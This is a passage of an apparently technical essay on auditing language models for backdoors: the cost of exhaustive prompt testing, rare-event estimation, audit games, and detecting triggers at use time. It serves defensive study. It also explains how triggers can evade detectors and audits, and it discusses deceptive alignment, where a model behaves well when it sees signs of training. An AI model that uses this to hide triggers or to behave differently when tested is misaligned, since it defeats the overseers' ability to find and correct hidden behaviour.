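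As a result, nobody knows how many arbitrary backdoors a working model can hold before its ordinary performance suffers. The fingerprinting result shows that the number can reach tens of thousands for one kind of trigger, but it doesn't show whether those fingerprints used free space or overwrote knowledge that the tests did not cover. Researchers also don't know whether interference depends mainly on the number of backdoors or on how similar they are. If each new backdoor disturbs many existing ones, the practical limit could be thousands of times lower than 880 million. If training instead builds a general lookup mechanism that keeps the entries separate, the limit could be much closer to the ceiling. Experiments with four or eight triggers cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

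## Testing by prompts: how many queries an exhaustive audit needs

Knowing exactly how many backdoors a working model can hold would be little help to an auditor who can only send prompts. To show that a model has no backdoor, the auditor has to rule out even one, and one backdoor takes up only 61 bits.

### One possible exception

Suppose an auditor already knows that a model behaves normally on every three-token string except perhaps one. If there are M strings, the model computes either the normal function or one of M functions with a single exception, which makes M + 1 possibilities. The VC dimension of this class is 1, because any one string can be normal or not, but no function misbehaves on two strings. Specifying the function takes about 51 bits, so the class is small by both measures of capacity.

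*On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992) uses a class of this kind to show that a function can be simple to store but hard to identify. Goldman and Kearns imagine a teacher who knows the function and picks labelled examples for a learner who knows only the class. The teaching dimension is the minimum number of examples the teacher needs to identify the hardest function in the class to the learner.

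If the model has an exception, the teacher needs only one example, the trigger. If the model is normal, the teacher has to show all M strings, because each normal answer rules out only the exception at that string. The teaching dimension is therefore M, the largest possible value for a class of M + 1 functions.

An auditor can't do better than this teacher, who already knows the answer and only has to prove it. Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help, because as long as every answer is normal, the auditor learns nothing about the remaining strings.

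Goldman and Kearns also show that removing the normal function from the class reduces the teaching dimension from M to 1. Anyone who knows the trigger can then identify the function with one example, but an auditor who doesn't know it may still have to try almost every string. The VC dimension can also exceed the teaching dimension. They construct a class of 1,024 functions with a VC dimension of 10 in which one example identifies any function. An auditor can therefore infer very little from capacity about the number of queries needed.

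Partial testing also does little to show whether a model has a trigger. Suppose the auditor initially thinks the model is equally likely to have one randomly placed trigger or none. After half of all strings have given normal answers, the probability of a trigger falls only from 50% to 33%. It reaches 1% when about 99% of the strings have given normal answers.

The vocabulary and the trigger length determine M, and the number of queries depends on M. A model with a thousandth of the parameters but the same vocabulary would need just as many queries.

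### The cost of trying every string

ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day, or about 29,000 a second, according to a figure cited in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026). An auditor who sent a million prompts a second would send about 35 times as many. The table shows how long it would take to try every trigger of a given length once, with no other text in the prompt.

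| Trigger length | Possible triggers | At 1,000 prompts a second | At a million prompts a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 131,072 | 2.2 minutes | 0.13 seconds |
| 2 tokens | 1.7 × 10^10 | 199 days | 4.8 hours |
| 3 tokens | 2.25 × 10^15 | 71,000 years | 71 years |
| 4 tokens | 3.0 × 10^20 | 9.4 billion years | 9.4 million years |

A backdoor might also need a particular kind of text around the trigger, such as a request for computer code. Testing each three-token string in 1,000 contexts would take 71,000 years at the faster rate.

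An auditor may need to try each prompt more than once, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful requests. When the model always chose its most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. If a trigger works only one time in ten, an auditor must try the prompt 29 times for a 95% chance of seeing it work. Trying every prompt that many times would raise the 71 years to about 2,100.

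An auditor can put many strings into one prompt. A text of 1,000 tokens contains 998 overlapping three-token strings. If the trigger works in the middle of unrelated text, packing strings this way greatly reduces the number of prompts needed, but the model must still process at least about one token per string.

Someone with the weights and enough computers could also avoid the limit on prompts. Processing a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, so processing every three-token string separately would take about 1.1 × 10^26 operations in the running example. 100,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second could do this in about a month, not counting the time to generate responses. A very large developer could barely manage to test every three-token trigger in one context. The same chips would need about 15,000 years to test every four-token trigger.

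### Finding one trigger and finding them all

A model with many triggers is much easier to catch. If K of the M strings are triggers and the auditor tries strings in random order without repeats, they find the first trigger after (M + 1)/(K + 1) queries on average. This holds wherever the attacker put the triggers, because the auditor's order is random.

| Triggers in the model | Average queries to find the first | Time to find the first | Average time to find the last |
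|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 36 years | 36 years |
| 1,000 | 2.2 × 10^12 | 26 days | 71 years |
| 1 million | 2.25 billion | 38 minutes | 71 years |
| 880 million | 2.6 million | 2.6 seconds | 71 years |

The times assume a million prompts a second, and the last row shows the most backdoors a model could hold at measured capacity. Testing such a model would reveal a first trigger within seconds, but finding it does not make the rest much easier to find. On average, the share of triggers found equals the share of strings tested, so ruling out any remaining trigger still takes all M queries.

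An auditor can, however, estimate how many triggers there are by testing random strings. If a billion strings include 400 triggers, the whole set should contain about 900 million, with a standard error of 5%. The auditor can then compare the estimate with the network's capacity. If the same test found 10,000 triggers, the estimate would be 22.5 billion, over five times the 4.2 billion arbitrary backdoors that could fit in the weight file. Either the triggers would have to follow some rule, or most of them would have to be misfires.

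### What a clean sample shows

If an auditor runs n random tests and finds no failures, they can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate p is below about 3/n. The probability of n clean tests is (1 − p)^n, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.0. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n.

This means if the rate were 3/n or higher, a clean result would occur at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean the model has a 95% chance of being safe.

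A million clean tests on random three-token strings give an upper limit of three in a million on the share of strings that are triggers. That still allows about 6.7 billion triggers, more than the weight file has room for if they are arbitrary, so the file size gives a tighter limit on the number of arbitrary backdoors. A billion clean tests reduce the limit to about 6.7 million triggers. To have a 95% chance of finding a trigger when only one exists, the auditor would have to test 95% of all three-token strings, which takes 68 years at a million prompts a second.

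The limit also applies only to the distribution of prompts the auditor sampled. If a million ordinary user prompts produce no failures, the auditor can conclude that fewer than about three in a million such prompts cause one. At ChatGPT's reported volume, that could still mean 7,500 failures a day. The auditor would learn almost nothing about strange strings that ordinary users never type. If the model behaves better when a prompt looks like a test, the result may not hold even for ordinary use.

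The limit also holds only if the tests are independent and the auditor recognises every failure that occurs. Testing 1,000 slight variations on each of 1,000 prompts does not count as a million independent tests. If the auditor's checks detect only half of all failures, the limit doubles to 6/n.

### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Researchers have looked for ways to estimate failure rates far below 3/n. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from each prompt's elicitation probability, the probability that the model's answer to it shows the behaviour in question. A prompt with an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 will usually seem harmless in a single test, but it is still more likely to elicit the behaviour than a prompt with a probability of one in a billion.

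Their method extrapolates from the highest elicitation probabilities in a small set of prompts. It assumes that the negative logarithm of the highest probability falls by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the highest probability is about 10^−6 among 100 prompts and 10^−5 among 1,000. The negative natural logarithm falls from 13.8 to 11.5, a factor of 5/6. Applying this factor twice more gives 8.0, so we expect a highest probability of about 3 in 10,000 among 100,000 prompts. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest values.

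They tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their set sizes, forecasts were that close 72% of the time. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts.

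Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude and assumed that prompts in later use come from the same distribution as those in the test. The method also needs risk to rise gradually from one prompt to the next, which doesn't happen with a backdoor that has an exact trigger. If a sample misses the trigger, its ten riskiest strings may be unrelated to the backdoor, so extending the line through them would not predict it.

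### Estimating rare outputs over random inputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a problem closer to the search for triggers. They drew random inputs from a fixed distribution and estimated how often a particular token was the model's most likely next token. They used small transformers with one, two or four layers, and chose tokens that came up at rates from one in 100,000 inputs to one in a billion. They measured the true rates by running each model on 2^32 (about four billion) inputs. They limited each estimation method to 2^16 (about 65,000) model calls, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

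Their most successful methods used importance sampling, which draws more inputs from where failures seem likely and then corrects for the oversampling. In the running example, an auditor might suspect 128 unusual tokens and test only strings that begin with one of them. These make up one in 1,024 of all strings, so each trigger found counts as 1/1,024 in the estimate. If all the triggers begin with those tokens, the auditor finds them 1,024 times as often and still gets the right total. The auditor finds nothing, and estimates zero, if the triggers all begin with other tokens.

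Wu and Hilton used gradients, which show how small changes in the input affect the output, to guide their search for inputs that produce a rare output. This works only if the search can find such inputs. They give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard hash function. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but anyone can easily estimate that output's probability by treating the hash as random.

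They therefore also tried methods that don't need to find any failures. One splits the model's internal activity on each input into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs. If the parts are independent, 65,000 real samples provide about four billion artificial ones. This method did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) returned to the same three models and found that the input searches often estimated the probability of the rarest tokens as exactly zero. The recombination method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. The paper's own method reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. For example, nine steps, each with a probability of one in ten, lead to an event with a probability of one in a billion. At each step, the method keeps the internal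 states that come closest to producing the token and randomly changes them.

This reduced the average bias, but the errors varied more from token to token and included some severe underestimates. The best method depends on how harmful each kind of error is. An auditor who mainly fears missing a catastrophe may prefer the one that overestimates.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) goes further and uses no samples. It shows that calculating from the weights can be more efficient than sampling for wide, simple networks whose weights are still random. Trained language models are much harder to analyse this way.

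Wu and Hilton suggest using such methods to look for models that behave well only in training. An auditor would choose a distribution wide enough to give every possible input some probability, and estimate how often the model does something catastrophic. In the running example, a single trigger among random three-token strings has a probability of 4.4 × 10^−16, about two million times smaller than that of the rarest event in either study. A separate detector that stays inactive on all other strings might also leave no trace in the internal activity that these methods extrapolate from.

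### Estimating rare outputs for a fixed prompt

Other methods keep the prompt fixed and estimate how often random sampling from the model produces a bad answer. Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and then correct the estimate for the change. Their method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

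They also found that harmless-looking changes of wording can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. For one harmful question, they estimated that Llama-3.1-8B had about a one in eight million chance of giving a harmful answer. For the riskiest of 25 rewordings, the estimate was 28%. A low estimate for one prompt is therefore weak evidence that its paraphrases are low-risk.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, instead train a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often. They checked the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, in models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For events that depended on particular tokens appearing, with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−7, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included.

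Liu and colleagues estimate the probability of a rare event without altering the model. They pause the model partway through its answers, copy the unfinished answers that seem to be heading for the event, and drop some of the others. They weight each copy to keep the final estimate unbiased. For an event with a probability of about one in 80,000 in a small story-writing model, the best versions of their method were about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. An auditor can reuse the same samples after changing the definition of a failure.

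*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a general framework for such analysis and describes the field as still at an early stage. When Yang and colleagues tried the paper's sampling method on events rarer than about one in 100,000, it found none.

| Study | What varies at random | Rarest event checked, approximately | Access used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Input | 10^−9 | Weights |
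| Parulekar and Liu | Input | 10^−9 | Weights |
| Angell and colleagues | Answer to a fixed prompt | 10^−4 | Weights |
| Yang and colleagues | Answer to a fixed prompt | 10^−9 | Weights |
| Liu and colleagues | Answer to a fixed prompt | 10^−5 | Internal activity |

An auditor who can only send prompts and read answers can't use any of the methods in the table. The last three also don't search for unknown triggers. A backdoored model may almost never misbehave on ordinary prompts but almost always misbehave on the trigger, so even a very precise estimate of how often it misbehaves on ordinary prompts would not reveal how often it does so on the trigger.

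### An audit as a game

So far the model has stayed the same during and after the audit. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, study a platform that may replace its model once the audit is over. The game has three steps:

1. The platform tells the auditor what class of models it uses, such as decision trees of a certain depth.
2. The auditor sends queries and records the answers.
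3. The platform may switch to any other model in the class that gives the same answers to those queries.

The auditor wants to know the model's demographic parity gap, which is the share of yes answers in one group of people minus the share in another. The gap can range from −1 to 1. After the audit, many models may still be consistent with the recorded answers. Godinot and colleagues measure the auditor's remaining uncertainty by the largest difference between the gaps of any two of these models, which they call the diameter. It is 0 if the answers determine the gap exactly and 2 if they don't narrow its range at all.

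If the class contains every possible function, the diameter is

2 − (share of the first group tested + share of the second group tested).

This formula does not depend on the model's answers, because an untested person's answer could still be yes or no, whatever the model has answered for everyone else. In the most extreme cases, all untested members of one group get yes and all those of the other get no, or the reverse. Testing 10% of each group leaves a diameter of 1.8. The auditor can decide how many people to test in each group, but no strategy for choosing people within a group beats picking them at random.

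### A model with limited memory

No language model can store an arbitrary answer to every possible input. Godinot and colleagues also analyse dictionaries, a simpler class of models with limited memory. A dictionary of memory m stores answers for m inputs and answers "no" to all others.

Each stored yes that the auditor finds uses up one unit of memory. If m′ units are left, the diameter is

min(u₁, m′)/n₁ + min(u₂, m′)/n₂,

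where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups and u₁ and u₂ are the numbers of untested people in them.

Godinot and colleagues ran one simulation with 1,000 inputs, 30% of them in the first group, and a dictionary with a memory of 500. Even with 300 well-chosen queries, they report a diameter of about 1, half the maximum. The formula gives about this value if the auditor divides the queries between the groups in proportion to their sizes and every query finds a stored yes. The remaining memory is then 200, and 200/300 + 200/700 ≈ 0.95. The same formula shows that the auditor could do better by testing all 300 inputs in the smaller group, which leaves a diameter of at most 500/700 ≈ 0.71. With more memory or fewer queries, well-chosen queries lose their advantage over random ones. In the simulation, the two were equal at 100 queries once the memory exceeded 70% of the inputs.

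A dictionary with a memory of 1 is the same as the earlier class with one possible exception, where the exception is a "yes". For the same 1,000 inputs, its diameter is less than 0.005 before the auditor makes any queries, because one answer can hardly change an average. Yet ruling out the exception takes all 1,000 queries. A model that is very easy to audit for an average can therefore still be as hard as possible to audit for a single backdoor.

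For averages, capacity does affect the number of queries. Godinot and colleagues cite a result by Yan and Zhang that random sampling reduces the diameter to ε after at most about (1/ε²) × log |H| queries, where |H| is the number of functions in the class and log |H| is the capacity. With the running example's file size and ε = 0.1, this upper limit is roughly 10^13 queries, ignoring constant factors, though fewer may be enough.

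### Experiments on three datasets

Godinot and colleagues tested the link between capacity and auditing on three datasets about people:

- StudentPerf has 395 students, and the task is to predict who passes an exam.
- COMPAS has 6,172 defendants, and the task is to predict who will reoffend.
- AdultIncome has 22,268 adults, and the task is to predict who earns at least $50,000.

The experiments used linear models, perceptrons, decision trees and gradient-boosted trees (which add up the outputs of many small trees), with 500 combinations of settings in all. They measured capacity by how well a model could fit random labels, and calculated the average diameter after a random audit of 10% of the data.

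The diameter rose with capacity on all three datasets. On StudentPerf and AdultIncome, it came close to its maximum for the most flexible models. The effect was smaller on COMPAS, where no model fitted random labels well. The models that predicted best on new data mostly had fairly low capacity and were easy to audit, at least on the two larger datasets.

However, a dishonest platform could evade the audit by choosing a different model, usually with little loss of accuracy. Godinot and colleagues compared the most accurate version of each type of model with the version that was hardest to audit. The loss of accuracy was below 1% in most cases, with exceptions for trees and linear models on StudentPerf.

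These results cover yes-or-no classifiers and one measure of fairness, and the models are far smaller than language models. The theorem also assumes that the model could be any function in the class. Training favours some functions over others, so an answer to one prompt usually reveals something about similar prompts. This helps an auditor predict ordinary behaviour, but an attacker can plant a backdoor that makes the model answer some prompts differently from similar ones.

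A developer can rule out a later switch by publishing a cryptographic hash of the weight file before the audit, provided someone can check the deployed file against it. The auditor should draw the test prompts only after the developer has fixed the weights in this way, so that the developer can't train the model on them. A model could memorise the expected answers to a very large test, since a billion arbitrary yes-or-no answers would take up only about 3.5% of the running example's measured capacity. The auditor would still not know which model the developer had fixed, because the original could already be any model consistent with the answers.

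### A procedure for the auditor

These results suggest the following procedure for an audit by prompts.

1. **State the trigger class.** Specify the length of the triggers, the text around them, and the behaviour that counts as a failure. Also state whether the model always chooses its most likely token or samples at random.
2. **Compute its size.** Multiply the number of triggers by the number of contexts and by the number of repeats each prompt needs. Divide by the available number of prompts a second to get the time.
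3. **Choose the kind of claim.** If the time is acceptable, test everything. Otherwise, choose a distribution of prompts and a failure rate to rule out, and run about three divided by that rate in independent tests. To rule out a rate of one in a million, for example, the auditor needs three million clean tests.
4. **Fix the model, then draw the tests.** Record a hash of the weights first, and keep the test prompts secret until then.
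5. **Report which was done.** Give the trigger class or the distribution, the number of tests, and any failures. For a clean sample, also give the number of triggers that could remain.

In the running example, an auditor who can run a million prompts a second could test all 17 billion two-token strings in under five hours. If none caused a failure, the auditor could report that no two-token string does so in the tested context when the model always chooses its most likely token. For three-token strings, the auditor might test a billion at random. If none of those caused a failure, the auditor could report with 95% confidence that fewer than three in a billion three-token strings do, which means up to 6.7 million triggers could remain.

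## Judging a single input: when a trigger can be recognised as it is used

In the running example, ruling out every three-token trigger in advance takes 71 years at a million prompts a second. But a backdoor does no harm until someone uses its trigger, which must then appear in the model's input. A defender who recognises the trigger at that point can block the input or discard the answer, without having searched for triggers beforehand. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), calls this dynamic detection. Static detection looks for a backdoor in a model without reference to any particular input. In theory, static detection can be infeasible, because for certain kinds of network someone can plant a backdoor that no feasible inspection of the weights would reliably reveal, as proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning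 Models* (2022) and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026).

### The game

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies dynamic detection as a game between an attacker and a defender. The game uses a class of functions that output yes or no, such as all the functions that a network of a given layout can compute.

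1. The attacker chooses a probability distribution over inputs and an original function from the class.
2. Chance picks the trigger by drawing one input from that distribution.
3. The attacker, who now knows the trigger, chooses an altered function from the same class. It must give the opposite answer on the trigger, and it may disagree with the original on at most a share ε of inputs drawn from the distribution.
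4. A coin toss decides what the defender receives, which is either the original function with a fresh random input or the altered function with the trigger.
5. The defender says which of the two it is.

The defender gets the complete function, including the weights if it is a network, and can run it on further random inputs. They know ε but never see the other function. The attacker knows the defender's method from the start. The defender's confidence is the probability of a correct verdict that they can guarantee against every attacker, and guessing alone gives 50%.

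In the running example, the distribution could give all 2^51 three-token strings the same probability. An attacker who changes the answer to just one string then has ε = 2^−51, or about 4.4 × 10^−16.

### Why the trigger must be random

Suppose the class consists of all functions that answer yes to exactly one string. If the attacker knew the trigger before choosing the original function, they could choose the original that answers yes to the trigger, and an altered function that answers yes to some other random string. The alteration in effect removes an old backdoor. The two functions differ on only two strings. Whichever one the defender receives, they see a function with one randomly placed yes, and a random string to which it almost certainly answers no. The two cases look the same, so the defender can do no better than guess at random, even though the VC dimension of this class is only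 1.

In the actual game, the attacker must choose the original function before the trigger is drawn at random. When all strings are equally likely, the original function almost certainly outputs no on the trigger. The altered function must output yes on it, so a defender who flags every input that produces a yes wins almost every time.

### The best achievable confidence

Christiano and colleagues prove that the highest confidence a defender can achieve is

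max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC × ε)),

where VC is the VC dimension of the class and Θ stands for "up to a constant factor". Writing d for the VC dimension, their proof shows that no defender can guarantee more than max(1/2, 1 − (d − 1)ε/2), and that one method guarantees at least max(1/2, 1 − 15dε).

The proof of the limit starts from a set of d inputs that the class shatters. The attacker gives d − 1 of them probability ε each and puts the rest of the probability on the last one. The attacker labels the d − 1 inputs at random, then later picks one of them at random as the trigger and flips its label. Because the class shatters the set, the class also contains the function with the flipped label. That function differs from the original only on one input of probability ε, so the attacker is allowed to use it.

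The defender sees random labels in either case and learns nothing from them. It can safely accept only the last input, because changing that input's label would exceed the permitted ε. The other inputs come up with total probability (d − 1)ε, and the defender is wrong half the time when they do.

The proof of the other half relies on predicting what the original function would have answered. The defender runs the function they received on a random sample of inputs, uses the results to predict the answer to the input in question, and compares this prediction with the function's actual answer. A mismatch suggests a trigger. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth showed in 1994 that m − 1 labelled examples are enough to predict the next label with an error rate of at most d/m.

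If the defender holds the altered function, a prediction can fail in two ways. One is that the sample includes an input whose answer the attacker changed. With a sample size of about 1/(5ε), this happens at most one time in five. The defender can make this kind of failure as rare as they like by repeating the procedure with fresh samples and taking a majority vote. About 920 repeats bring its probability below 1%, and every further 460 divide it by ten.

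The other possibility is that the original answer to this particular input is hard to predict even from a clean sample. Repeating doesn't fix that, because the same input may be hard every time. This risk limits the guarantee to 1 − 15dε.

Voting makes a large difference when ε is small. By the same reasoning, a defender who relied on a single prediction could only reduce the error to about √(2dε). With d = 10^10 and one altered string out of 2^51, the error would be 0.3%, compared with less than 0.01% with voting.

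Christiano and colleagues also describe a defence that starts from the function the defender received instead of learning a new one. The defender draws a random function from its neighbourhood, favouring functions that rarely disagree with it, and checks whether the two agree on the input. With a suitable setting, changing a share ε of the original function's answers raises the probability of drawing any particular function by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4. If a draw around the original would get the trigger wrong one time in a million, a draw around the altered function would therefore do so at most about seven times in a million. This guarantee is weaker than the vote's by a logarithmic factor.

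### A class with a VC dimension of 10^10

According to ARC, a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters, so 10^10 is a reasonable round figure for a model like the running example. The proof's constants then give the following confidence levels.

| Share of inputs changed (ε) | Confidence the method guarantees | Most that any method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−10 | 50% | 50% |
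| 10^−11 | 50% | 95% |
| 10^−12 | 85% | 99.5% |
| 10^−13 | 98.5% | 99.95% |
| 10^−14 | 99.85% | 99.995% |
| 4.4 × 10^−16 (one three-token string) | 99.993% | 99.9998% |

At ε = 10^−10, the defender would do about as well by guessing. Confidence becomes high only when ε is far smaller, and the table does not establish what the best method achieves at 10^−11.

In the game, rarer triggers are easier to recognise, although they are harder to find by searching with random prompts. An attacker who may change hardly any answers has to choose a very odd function, and the answers to other inputs then show what a more normal function would have returned. Recognising triggers as they are used could complement searching for them with prompts, provided that an auditor who hits a changed answer by chance can tell that it is wrong.

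Capacity also matters here, unlike in a search by prompts. If one class has ten times the VC dimension of another, its ε must be ten times smaller for the same guarantee. More flexible classes contain more functions that differ in only a few places, so a single changed answer looks less unusual.

An auditor can use an overestimate of the VC dimension, because it only makes the guarantee more cautious. The bounds for deep ReLU networks are too loose for this, but the weight file's limit of 1.28 × 10^11 is tight enough to guarantee 99.9% confidence even with a single altered three-token string.

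### When the defender has limited time

These guarantees assume unlimited computation. The prediction method in the proof takes exponential time, so nobody could run it on a language model. Christiano and colleagues therefore also ask what a defender can achieve in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length.

If a polynomial-time algorithm can, with high probability, approximately learn any function in the class from random examples, the defender can use it to make the predictions. Every class that is efficiently learnable in this sense is therefore efficiently defendable if ε is small enough.

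The reverse does not hold, at least when programs can consult an enormous shared table of random bits. Christiano and colleagues construct a class of random functions that nobody can learn efficiently. Any two of the functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no permitted alteration to make. They then give each function one exception, listed in its description. The attacker can now plant a backdoor, but the defender only has to read the description and check whether the input is the exception, which can be much easier than learning the function.

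Efficient defence is impossible for polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which ARC describes as essentially as expressive as neural networks, under two cryptographic assumptions. One is that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The other is that a program can be efficiently scrambled so that nobody can feasibly tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. An attacker can then change a circuit's output on just one of its 2^n possible inputs, where n is the input length in bits, and no polynomial-time defender will do noticeably better than a coin toss at recognising that input as the trigger. A defender with unlimited time would succeed almost every time, because the circuit and the input contain the information needed.

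Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such a circuit. ARC still takes the result as a warning, because most trained networks remain largely unreadable to people. It adds that a defender with the attacker's secret key could easily tell the two functions apart, so information about how a model was made may help where the model alone does not.

### Looking at how the answer came about

Decision trees are a more encouraging case. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, where each answer leads to another question or to a final verdict, called a leaf. Christiano and colleagues show that if all inputs are equally likely, a defender can recognise triggers in the time it takes to evaluate the tree once. The defender counts the questions on the input's path and flags the input if there are too many.

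Suppose a tree has at most 1,000 leaves and the defender wants 99% confidence. Each different question on a path halves the share of inputs that follow it, so fewer than one input in 100,000 reaches a leaf at the end of 17 different questions. Even if all 1,000 leaves were that rare, a random input would reach one of them less than 1% of the time. The defender can therefore flag any input that needs 17 or more questions and raise few false alarms.

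This catches triggers because the attacker can single out a rare input only by asking many questions about it. The original and altered trees disagree on every input that reaches the same leaf as the trigger in both trees, so these inputs can make up at most a share ε. If ε is below 10^−10 and the trigger's path in the original tree has 16 questions or fewer, its path in the altered tree must have at least 17.

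Christiano and colleagues call a defence mechanistic if it relies on how a function computes its answer, as this one does, instead of running the function on other inputs. A natural mechanistic defence for logical formulas, flagging any input that produces an unusual combination of signals somewhere inside the formula, can fail. Thomas Read found a formula with a single-input backdoor in which every part receives each possible combination of signals at least an eighth of the time on random inputs, so the trigger produces no rare combination anywhere. The same function written more plainly would contain a part that is almost never active except on the trigger, so a defender might have to rewrite the formula before inspecting it.

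Researchers have built similar practical detectors, though without such proofs. *TrustVLA* (2026) describes one for vision-language-action models, which control robots from camera images and instructions. The detector scores the model's internal activity on every frame and sets its alarm threshold using clean runs alone, so it needs no examples of triggers. For language models, the survey *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025) finds that many detectors react to statistical or behavioural traces of known attacks, so an attacker who adapts may evade them.

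Christiano's 2026 post *Returning to ARC* says that nobody can yet tell from a model's activations when it is failing. The research centre now aims to find mechanistic explanations of networks automatically, and Christiano gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time.

### How well the game fits real models

A defender could replace the exponential-time predictor with ordinary training, by training several new models on the suspect model's answers to random inputs and letting them vote. ARC calls this "distillation plus ensembling". The theorem's guarantee does not automatically apply, because ordinary training may not predict as well as the ideal method. Even the ideal method needs a great many answers. For a single altered three-token string, each sample in the proof covers about a fifth of all the strings.

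The restriction to yes-or-no answers seems less serious. In the running example, we can write the choice among 1,024 responses as ten binary digits and treat each digit as a separate function. A trigger that changes the response changes at least one digit, so the defender can run the test once for each digit, though this could produce up to ten times as many false alarms. Free text is harder, because two equally good answers may differ in almost every word. ARC suggests ignoring unimportant differences such as phrasing, but someone would have to decide which differences are unimportant.

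False alarms matter more in practice than in the game, where half of all inputs are triggers. With a VC dimension of 10^10 and one altered string, the proof allows up to about four false alarms per 100,000 clean inputs. At that rate, a service with 2.5 billion messages a day would flag about 110,000 of them, nearly all harmless.

The largest gap between the game and reality is that real triggers need not be random. A predictor that is wrong on only one three-token string in a million is still wrong on more than two billion strings. An attacker who can identify these strings can choose one as the trigger. If answers are yes-or-no, the altered answer will then match the wrong prediction, and the vote will not flag the input. The attacker can also pick a string that never occurs in the distribution the defender samples from, and the theorem gives no guarantee for such a string.

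The problem is worse for conditional policies that arise in training. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well as long as it sees signs that it is in training. ARC argues that ε would probably be small enough for the theorem in such a case. If the deceptive model differed from a well-behaved one on more than about 1/VC of the training inputs, training would expose and remove the differences. But the model's own reasoning, not chance, would determine which inputs act as triggers. Training new models to predict the old one's answers might also reproduce the deception.

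### Defences that start from other assumptions

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) reverses what is chosen and what is left to chance. The attacker may pick the input, while the distribution and the correct answers come from nature. The defender only wants a trustworthy answer for that input and doesn't try to decide whether it is a trigger.

Suppose, for example, that a calculator adds correctly except for certain pairs of numbers that an attacker has chosen. To add x and y, the defender picks a random number r, has the calculator work out x + r and y − r, and then adds the two results. If the numbers wrap around, as on a clock, each step on its own looks like a random sum, so the attacker's pairs almost never come up. Repeating this with new values of r and taking the most common result removes the remaining errors.

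Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for data whose correct answers lie close to a linear function or a polynomial. For linear functions, the defender queries the model at two random points on a line through the suspicious input, extrapolates to that input, repeats this for several lines, and takes the median. The number of queries does not depend on the input dimension, but the permitted error grows in proportion to that dimension. The defender needs no access to the weights.

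This solves the problem of chosen triggers, but only for tasks with a suitable structure. In *Backdoors in ML*, notes on an MIT lecture, Alam and Saalmann (2026) list as an open question whether natural language has such structure. They also explain that a more general defence, averaging the model's answers over small random changes to the input, can fail. An attacker can corrupt the model's answers to all the inputs near a chosen one, so the average is wrong too.

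Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, limits the attacker instead. Christiano and colleagues let the attacker write any function in the class directly, but many real attackers can only poison the training data by adding examples that pair the trigger with the unwanted response. The model then has to learn from examples which inputs are triggers. A defender with equally many labelled examples can repeat the same training and learn the rule too, so the attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. The cryptographic obstacle for circuits therefore does not arise for this kind of attack.

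Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was large. After training on 10,000 triggers, the backdoored models distinguished new triggers from other lists with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85–93% accuracy. In the other version, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. The backdoored models memorised most of their training examples, but both they and the defender's models remained about 50% accurate on new lists.

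In both versions, half of all lists were triggers, and the defender started with labelled examples of them. Someone defending against a single rare trigger has no such examples. Kaneko also tried to generate such examples with an existing search method that uses the backdoored model. The triggers in this test were texts that contained every string in a secret set. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many. With ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples.

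## Auditing through weights, fine-tuning and training records

An auditor who has the model's weights or training records, or who can train the model further, can look for hidden behaviours without having a trigger, whereas a defender who judges inputs one at a time has to wait for a trigger to appear.

### Limiting what an adapter can contain

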